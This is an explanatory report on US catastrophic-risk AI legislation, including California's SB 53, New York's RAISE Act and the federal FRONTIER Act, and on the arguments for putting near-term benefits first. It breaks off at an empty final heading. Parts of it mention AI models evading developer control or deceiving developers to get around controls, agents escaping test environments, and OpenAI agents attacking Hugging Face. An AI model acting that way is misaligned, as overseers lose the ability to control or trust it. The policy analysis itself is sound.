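# Near-term AI benefits and catastrophic-risk legislation: whether gains such as faster science should come first

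## What catastrophic-risk laws require, and what the dispute is about

Catastrophic-risk laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to plan for disasters and to tell the public and the authorities how they do it. These laws define a disaster as a single event in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and members of Congress have proposed federal versions.

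The dispute is about priorities. Innovation-focused policy groups argue that rules aimed at disasters that have not happened threaten near-term benefits, meaning gains from current or soon-expected AI, such as faster research and better diagnosis. Other critics want legislators to deal first with everyday harms, meaning damage that AI does below the catastrophic threshold through fraud, deepfakes, biased decisions or injury to vulnerable users. Supporters of the laws answer that safeguards against disaster cost little and also reduce everyday harms. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure against misuse of a model or loss of control over it, whether required by law or adopted voluntarily. The strength of these arguments depends largely on what the laws require companies to do.

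### Why the laws single out frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of the field. California's statute, Senate Bill 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines the term more narrowly, as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks.

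The bill uses training computation, counted in operations, as a proxy for how dangerous a model could be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave two reasons for this in its September analysis. Progress in AI has come mostly from putting more resources into training, so the most capable models at any moment are generally the ones trained with the most computation. A developer also knows its computing budget in advance, so it can tell early whether the law will apply. But the proxy is rough and will become less accurate. The committee noted that as training becomes more efficient, a developer may need less computation to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. The statute therefore requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027.

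California justifies a separate law for these models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what search engines and other earlier technology already posed. A search engine can already point someone to literature on deadly pathogens, but the committee argued that a frontier model can also pull that literature together and guide the user through making one. It made a similar argument about hacking, where large attacks used to require a skilled programmer.

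The committee acknowledged that deepfakes, bias and privacy violations have already had real-world effects, while mass harm by malicious users and loss of human control are less established and remain scientifically disputed. Legislators therefore face what the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave no time to act if capabilities jump suddenly.

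### SB 1047, the veto and the working group

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 by Senator Scott Wiener, passed the legislature in 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. As the committee describes it, the bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training, including cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and the bill prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, and companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set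 auditing standards. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to using size to decide which models the law would cover. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, so a law that covered only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system operates and applied the same strict standards to basic functions as to critical decisions or the use of sensitive data.

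That message contains the arguments of both later camps of critics. Newsom warned that the bill might curtail innovation that serves the public good, and he pointed to more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He still acknowledged that there was a problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence.

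To get that evidence, he commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its report, published in June 2025, emphasized disclosure. One of its precedents was the tobacco industry, whose companies knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it. The group reasoned that AI developers likewise know more about their models than outsiders do, so the law should require them to disclose what they know. It also recommended an incident-reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

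Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, and legislators then cut it back further. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes the July 2025 version, under which the Attorney General would still receive incident reports and decide by regulation which developers the law covered. The committee's amendments that month added yearly outside audits from 2030. By September, legislators had removed the audits and the Attorney General's rulemaking power, and had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, supported it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed it; the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it, though some of these positions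 may predate the last cuts.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. SB 53 imposes lighter duties than SB 1047 but keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, so the objection about small models applies equally to both. The legislature concedes in its findings that smaller developers' models may need further legislation.

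### What SB 53 requires

**Who is covered.** A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the substantive obligations apply to large frontier developers.

**What counts as catastrophic risk.** The definition does a lot of work, because nearly every duty refers back to it. AGORA's copy of the statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also have one of three causes:

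- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

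Small changes of wording between July and September 2025 moved a good deal out of reach. The July text spoke of a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct"; the enacted text has only the single incident. A fraud campaign that uses AI to take $2,000 from each of a million people would cost $2 billion and, on the natural reading, still fall outside. The July text also covered a model that *assists* in a cyberattack. Under the final cyberattack clause the model has to act more or less on its own, so a criminal gang that uses one as a tool does not trigger it, however large the damage. (The threshold for casualties moved the other way, from more than 100 people to more than 50.)

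**The safety framework.** A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework": its plan for testing models for catastrophic risk and reducing that risk. The framework must describe, among other things:

- the capability thresholds at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic;
- the mitigations it applies once a model crosses them;
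- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need in order to run the model;
- how it manages risk from models that it uses only internally.

It must review the framework at least once a year and must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

**Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer must publish a short report on or before the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering items such as the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The system card or model card that companies already publish with a release meets this requirement if it contains the required information. Large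 developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

**Incident reports.** SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the authorities within 15 days of discovery: theft of or tampering with model weights, but only if it leads to death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

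**Whistleblowers.** The statute protects employees of frontier developers who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not silence or punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company about a breach of the statute, or about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a monthly update. An employee who faces retaliation can sue, and a court can make the company pay the legal fees.

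**Penalties.** A large developer that fails to publish or report, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to enforce it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they share some of the duties.

The statute requires developers to explain, as the committee put it, "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk, but it prescribes no particular safeguard and no test that a model must pass. Developers don't need a licence or the state's approval to train or release a model, and no official can order them to withdraw one. The closest thing to a substantive obligation is the rule that a company must keep the promises in its own framework, which it writes itself.

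Some advocates of stronger regulation think this far too little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Anthropic argued, in endorsing the bill, that competition gives companies a growing incentive to scale back their voluntary safety and disclosure programmes, and that a legal duty on all of them takes that incentive away. This seems right, but it is a reason to keep existing practice in place and does little to show that existing practice is good enough.

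### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a different kind of law from California's SB 53 but now closely resembles it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments addressed this by aligning the act with SB 53. She signed them on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act now defines large developers by revenue, as California does, instead of by computing power.

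New York's act differs from California's in two ways that matter in practice. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. According to Davis Polk, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will also administer the act, and the department can write rules under it. California gave no agency comparable power.

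Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The sponsors of the main federal bill list it with SB 53 and RAISE among the state laws their bill targets, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* includes Illinois among the states that have enacted safeguards.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced that federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the bill goes further than the state laws. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as theirs but adds help with cyber weapons, which SB 53 left out. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to model weights even if no one was hurt. Safety frameworks would have to meet minimum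 requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, so a company could no longer decide alone what its framework contains. Large developers would undergo an independent audit every year. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to retain a government-licensed "independent verification organization" with access to unredacted records at any time.

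The biggest difference from the state laws is that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Penalties for disobeying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day.

Anthropic has drafted an alternative, called AEGIS, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. It has the same casualty and damage figures but a narrower power to stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, and no other agency could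 suspend a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order does to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The court would therefore have to consider the gains forgone while nobody can use the model, but the judge would decide whether to weigh the harm of keeping it in use.

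Anthropic has some reason to fear the executive branch. In June, the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The company's head of federal affairs said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a dangerous model based on an evaluator's assessment, in a reply quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He also promised to revise the wording on preemption, which means federal law overriding state laws. Both AEGIS and the FRONTIER Act contain some form of preemption.

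| | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | AEGIS draft (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Signed; in force from 1 January 2027 | In committee in the House | Unintroduced draft, under revision |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above a revenue line | 10²⁶ operations; two higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for blocking a model |
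| Main duties | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours | The same kinds of duty, plus minimum standards, yearly audits and, for the largest, licensed verifiers | Safety framework, transparency and incident reports, registered evaluators without licences |
| Power to stop a model | None | Commerce, by order of 45 or 90 days | A federal court, at Commerce's request |

The table gives no size threshold for AEGIS. Quartz (2026) reported that the draft is based on a policy framework Anthropic published in June, which proposed a computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, lower than the others, for companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

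None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reports that talks on a safety bill had stalled by late September. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier-model legislation and sees Republican interest too, but thinks divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

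### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about these laws tend to combine at least three separate questions: how likely a catastrophe is, how much the law would burden companies, and whether it would prevent harm. A person can answer these in any combination. Someone may think an AI-assisted pandemic very unlikely and still accept a law that requires a rich company to produce a few documents a year. Another person may oppose SB 53, despite thinking such a pandemic quite likely, because they believe a published plan will not prevent it.

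SB 53 does not delay releases, because a developer can publish the transparency report on the same day as the model. The law could reduce AI's benefits only indirectly, through compliance costs, caution about what to release, or safeguards that a developer adopts under its framework and that hinder legitimate research. The FRONTIER Act could reduce benefits directly, because nobody can use a model while it is under a suspension order. Evidence about the effects of one text therefore does not apply to the other.

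*Do they displace action on everyday harms?* SB 53's definitions leave out most fraud, bias and deepfakes, but a law can leave out a problem without preventing anyone from solving it. Newsom signed his dozen or so bills on known risks in the same month that SB 1047 was awaiting his decision. Catastrophic-risk laws would displace action on present harms only if legislators spent time, money or political goodwill on them that they would otherwise have spent on those harms, or if a federal deal on catastrophic risk overrode state laws that protect people now. Determining whether either has happened requires evidence about legislatures and budgets.

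*Are the disasters likely enough to justify the laws?* In 2026 AI agents escaped test environments and malicious users ran cyber-espionage with AI tools, but Business Today observes that none of these incidents caused mass casualties or billions of dollars in destruction. How likely a disaster must be to justify a law depends on how burdensome the law is and how much it reduces the danger, so this question can't be settled apart from the other two. The FRONTIER Act would still require licensed verifiers to judge, for each model, whether the developer had reached an "acceptable" level of mitigation. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines this as enough to ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but gives no method for weighing possible benefits, such as undiscovered cures, against deaths that may never happen.

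## The case for putting benefits first

Several think tanks and trade groups want AI policy to start from the gains and manage the risks along the way. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a research institute that promotes the use of data and AI, makes the broadest case for this in *America Is Building AI Guardrails, But Where Is the Road Forward?* (2026). He accepts that AI might displace workers, enable cyberattacks or go rogue, and says these risks deserve serious attention. But he argues that people who look only at the risks overlook what the United States will miss if it fails to use the technology.

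Castro compares AI with transport and health. Transport officials try to reduce accidents, but they also want people and goods to move. Health officials consider safety, but their ultimate aim is longer and healthier lives. Safety, he argues, should likewise be one of several goals of AI policy, and the overall aim should be the greatest benefit. He therefore opposes pauses in research, moratoriums on data centres and delays to the release of new frontier models.

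Castro's alternative is a national strategy modelled on the National Broadband Plan of 2010. It could pick the ten sectors where AI promises the largest gains over the next decade, give federal agencies clear responsibilities, set adoption targets, pay for demonstration projects and identify old rules that hinder adoption. Every year, agencies would have to explain to Congress where they had fallen short. He notes that the move to electronic health records took about $40 billion of federal money, and he expects AI to need similar leadership in health care.

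Most of the obstacles he lists have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. He names data-protection law, antitrust enforcement, export controls, and licensing boards on which doctors decide whether to admit AI services that would compete with them. All of these would remain if California repealed SB 53. His worry about "kill switches" is more relevant. Foreign customers may avoid American AI if they think Washington could cut them off at any time, and the suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would give them a reason to think so. But they already have that reason, because the government made Anthropic suspend its best models in June 2026 without any frontier statute. A law that set conditions and time limits on suspensions might even reassure them.

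The analogy also proves less than Castro needs. In transport and health, the state often demands evidence of safety before the benefits begin, as when it certifies an airliner before it carries passengers or approves a new drug before it is sold. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act goes nearly that far. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, used a health comparison for the opposite purpose, likening a possible system of government clearance for frontier models to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, as National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* recounts. The comparison with transport and health supports having several goals, but it leaves open how much safety to require. Castro ends by asking for both guardrails and roads, so his disagreement with the supporters of SB 53 is largely about how legislators spend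 their time.

### Opportunity cost

The economic argument behind this position is about opportunity cost, meaning the gains forgone because a rule delays, narrows or prevents a use of AI. In *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Joshua Levine argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity, so its effects spread through many industries. It also helps people invent other things, such as drugs and materials. In his view, a rule that discourages experiments with AI therefore causes losses in every field where someone would have experimented. In the short run, society pays to administer the rule and loses some output. In the long run, it loses products that people would otherwise have built, and those losses are very hard to count.

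Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, another group that wants lighter regulation, argues in Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* that AlphaFold exists because researchers were free to release imperfect models and improve them in the open. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Barkley opposes the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would make developers strictly liable for "unreasonably dangerous" AI. The example doesn't support the same objection to the catastrophic-risk laws. AlphaFold does one specialised job and took far less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so SB 53 would not have applied to it.

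Levine relies mainly on a comparison with Europe. Of the 50 largest technology companies by market value, 36 are American and 3 are European, and he calls the European Union's habit of regulating foreseeable harms in advance a key cause of the gap. This is weak evidence, because most of the American giants were already dominant when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, and the two economies differ in many other ways, including capital markets and language. Levine argues more convincingly that requiring approval every time a company alters a model or puts it to a new task would slow down manufacturers who constantly adjust their software.

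The opportunity-cost argument counts against a law only if the law stops or delays something useful, so it applies much better to the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders than to SB 53's publication requirement. A suspension order would take a model away from every hospital and laboratory that relied on it, including those whose work posed no danger.

The opportunity cost of safeguards still has to be weighed against the harm they might prevent. A pandemic that a safeguard prevented would be as invisible as a drug that nobody discovered. Levine reasonably asks legislators to be as sceptical about rules as they are about technology, but that doesn't help them judge which loss would be larger.

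A disaster, or even the fear of one, could also deprive the public of some of AI's benefits. Castro worries that only 38% of Americans are excited about AI, against 84% of Chinese, and he thinks gloomy political rhetoric discourages investment and adoption. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, recommend legislation to ease the same public concern. Neither side has shown that its approach would work. Schonander and MacCarthy cite a survey in which almost half of Americans had little or no trust in the government to regulate AI effectively, so it is doubtful that a new law would reassure them much.

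### Regulating uses instead of models

Andrew Ng, a pioneer of machine learning, thinks the frontier laws regulate the wrong thing because he sees safety as a property of an application, not of the technology inside it. *How should AI be regulated?*, an online essay, gives his analogy of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes him as saying that AI models, like motors, have vastly more beneficial uses than harmful ones. The free-market R Street Institute made a similar argument about SB 1047 in *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* (2024), which asked legislators to regulate applications according to a rational assessment of their risk.

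This works well for many everyday harms. A bank that uses a model to score loan applicants is easy to find, holds a licence and has a lot to lose by breaking the rules, so regulators can enforce lending rules against it. The regulator also knows what the model is used for, which the developer may not.

Rules about how people use chatbots work badly against criminals. Someone who wants to release a pathogen has already decided to commit mass murder, and another rule will not change their mind. Those who supply the model, the materials or the equipment can still refuse to help. Ng's argument therefore holds for catastrophic risk only if such rules would deter dangerous users, or if the model adds little to what those users could do anyway.

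Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the second possibility. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he argues that the real risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons comes from access to dangerous precursor materials. That is a good reason to control the materials, but it would justify leaving the models unregulated only if materials were the sole obstacle. California's legislators passed SB 53 on the view that expert guidance matters too.

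Rinehart also pointed out that training a model to behave well does little to stop malicious users, and that leading companies now rely on filters, monitoring and human oversight outside the model. He may well be right, but the developer usually runs those systems. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) fits this fact better than Ng's does. It would aim a frontier statute at large developers as companies, instead of at models or uses. SB 53 already does this to a degree, because its heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and a safety framework has to describe the company's mitigations, whether they are inside or outside the model.

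Loss of control is even harder for the use-based approach to address. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* lists the incident among the reasons AI executives called for slower development. The agents were OpenAI's own, so a rule about what customers may do with a product would not have applied.

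A milder version of the argument avoids these problems and is compatible with supporting SB 53. Bronwyn Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, writes that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing it at the frontier, and that developers cannot manage it alone.

The camp does not always welcome rules on uses, either. When these scholars say that government should regulate uses, they mostly mean that it should punish harm after it happens. Colorado's AI law puts duties on organisations that deploy high-risk systems, which resembles regulating applications, but Levine classifies it as "model regulation" and treats it as a cautionary example. Adam Thierer of R Street, in his testimony to the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), asked Congress to override state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments.

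### Whether existing law is enough

Much of the law needed for that is already in place. Thierer told the subcommittee that every state has general laws it can apply to AI. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that consumer-protection, anti-discrimination and data-security laws cover AI as they cover anything else. Lawsuits against AI companies support his point. Schonander and MacCarthy report that people are suing for defamation and wrongful death, and that one case has ended in a settlement.

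R Street's 2024 article limited its claim to "individualized" risks, most of which it said "can be addressed by enforcing existing laws". Lawsuits after the fact work when somebody can identify the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer can pay. A frontier company could probably pay for the $1 billion of damage at which California's definition begins, but not for a pandemic. Since a company can lose no more than it owns, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent harms that far exceed its assets. Schonander and MacCarthy accept that existing law applies to AI and want Congress to affirm this, but they also want a separate law for catastrophic risk.

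Another weakness of the argument is that some in this camp have opposed new liability for developers as well as new regulation. Lawsuits can replace safety rules only if developers expect to lose some cases. R Street objected to SB 1047 because a developer might have to pay when someone else retrained its open-source model to spread malware, and Barkley objects to the strict liability in the AI LEAD Act. Each objection may be sound, but the more liability legislators rule out, the less lawsuits can do in place of safety rules. Thierer leaves more room for lawsuits. He told Congress that it could consider "tailored liability rules" at the federal level.

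### Paperwork and harm

As SB 53 neared its final vote, the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, raised a different objection. A policy analyst wrote for the group that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and lacks clear standards. Reed Albergotti (2025) relayed the criticism in his Semafor column *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*.

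This description is mostly accurate, since SB 53's penalties apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. Breaking the safety framework can be more than a paperwork offence, however, because a company can do it by skipping a test it promised to run. But legislators often require documents because of what they make possible. A listed company that publishes no accounts breaks the law before any investor loses money, because accounts published after the loss come too late. The Chamber's objection succeeds only if the reports leave developers' conduct unchanged and give outsiders no useful information. That could happen, particularly since each company writes its own framework. The "compliance minefield" that the analyst feared looks less likely, because the California State Assembly's analysis records an exemption for statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

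The history of the objection also counts against it. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* traces how the industry's complaints changed with the bill. Opponents of SB 1047, including the Chamber of Progress, warned that its liability provisions would stifle small companies. SB 53 dropped those provisions, and the industry complained instead about needless paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Those who make the later objection seem to want developers penalised for actual harm, but SB 1047 would have done that, and the Chamber opposed it too.

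Some criticisms of SB 53 apply to earlier drafts. In August 2025, Thierer and Kevin Frazier, in R Street's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, repeated the Chamber's warning about "scope creep", arguing that nobody could say who counted as a large developer because the attorney general would decide later. The final text removed that power and left it to the legislature to change the definition, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

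OpenAI was worried about the longer run, and warned California that it might create "the CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, began as a simple duty to check a project's effects on the environment and became a way to tie up housing in court for years. Small duties do sometimes grow like this, but CEQA grew largely because private opponents of a project can sue under it, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's safety duties. If a legislature later gave everyone the right to sue, OpenAI's comparison would be much stronger.

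### What the different groups would accept

These groups disagree a good deal about what Congress should do. The Center for Data Innovation is among the more accommodating. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, Michelle Lopes Maldonado (2026) wrote for the centre, in *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, that the draft's core architecture moved in the right direction. She praised its transparency duties, independent audits by licensed verifiers and single federal standard. The draft was substantial, with 269 pages and provisions that included mandatory outside audits and civil penalties (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, 2026, *US Federal*).

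Levine identified audits as one of the places where regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to steer their regulator, is most likely. Start-ups and open-source developers often can't afford the lawyers and auditors that large firms can. So Maldonado and Levine, who both want AI to spread quickly, disagree about whether the federal bill's central mechanism would help or do harm.

Juan Londoño, also at Cato, would accept a narrow federal law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), he thinks a national framework could benefit consumers and industry if it overrides state laws. After the November elections, he added in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* (2026) that the law would need a clear threshold for what counts as catastrophic and a judge to check the executive's power. Anthropic's AEGIS draft comes close to meeting the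 second requirement.

Thierer wants Congress to override state frontier laws and leave the safety of frontier models to federal bodies, with more money and authority if they need it. The oversight he supports stops well short of prohibition. In R Street's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), he and Nicholas Thielman attack a bill that would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet department to control it and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their objections to that bill are serious but have almost no bearing on SB 53.

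Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, is warier of early rules. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his review of a book that calls for a halt to the most advanced AI, he treats the halt as an extreme proposal to outlaw promising progress. On Gingrich 360's *Episode 985* in June 2026, he said that the full benefits and risks of AI are still unknown, and warned that China could gain an economic and military advantage by adopting good-enough models faster, even if American models stay better. The first remark could support either waiting or taking modest precautions in the meantime. If he is right about China, putting AI to use may matter more than being first to the frontier, and rules that apply only to frontier developers may do less damage than this camp fears.

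The Taxpayers Protection Alliance opposes even government help with AI adoption. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, it regrets that the White House favours grants and tax incentives to get small businesses to use AI. Castro, by contrast, would spend federal money on that kind of adoption.

Most of them dislike a patchwork of state laws. In R Street's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that a Democratic Congress will not pass comprehensive legislation and that the patchwork will keep growing. He expects growth in laws on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robotics, none of which is the subject of the frontier laws. States had already legislated on deepfakes. According to Levine's figures from 2025, 18 states had criminalised AI-generated pornography made without the subject's consent, and 14 had laws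 on election deepfakes.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is fair for AI legislation in general but weak for catastrophic-risk laws, because state frontier laws are much more alike. CSIS found the same four measures recurring across American and international texts: a safety framework, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation. OpenAI, which had earlier warned of another CEQA, now says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) that the laws of California, New York and Illinois show a meaningful consensus that Congress should adopt nationally.

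Money and business interests are visible on both sides. The Chamber of Progress represents technology companies, and Ng has a stake in several AI start-ups. Reason, whose writers oppose these laws, reports that the AI safety movement has received hundreds of millions of dollars from backers including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and, before his downfall, Sam Bankman-Fried.

### The Trump administration

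The White House has been this camp's most powerful but erratic ally. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to halt state-by-state AI regulation. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and called for a task force of government lawyers to challenge them. The National Law Review reports that the Justice Department set up the task force in January, but Commerce's evaluation stalled.

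In March 2026 the administration published a four-page National Policy Framework, in which it asked Congress for uniform national rules, relied on existing agencies and opposed state laws that regulate how companies develop models. In *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy*, Chilson (2026) compared the framework to the term sheet that opens a business negotiation, in response to critics who called it empty. Ng also welcomed it and urged a scientific approach to weighing benefits against likely harms.

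Within two months the administration was considering whether to require government clearance before some frontier models could go on sale, a much stricter rule than SB 53. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears that attackers would exploit software flaws faster. Hassett made his comparison with drug approval during this period, and the forced suspension of Anthropic's models followed in June.

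By September Trump was dismissing the danger altogether. On the 14th, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. In another post, quoted by Business Standard, he said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a strong and smart" president. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Levine's theory of capture offers a reason for companies to call for regulation, since he expects large companies to favour rules that hurt their smaller rivals more, but it is hard to reconcile with Trump's prediction that the rules would bankrupt the industry's leaders.

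Trump himself and others in the party were less categorical. According to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*, Trump told a conference that same day that "we have to be a little bit careful", though without stopping an industry. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Senate Republican leader John Thune said guardrails for frontier models made sense to him.

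Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Londoño expects the threat of a veto to push the new Congress towards a light-touch law. Trump's statements this autumn make it hard to predict whether he would sign even that.

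## The case for legislating against catastrophe first

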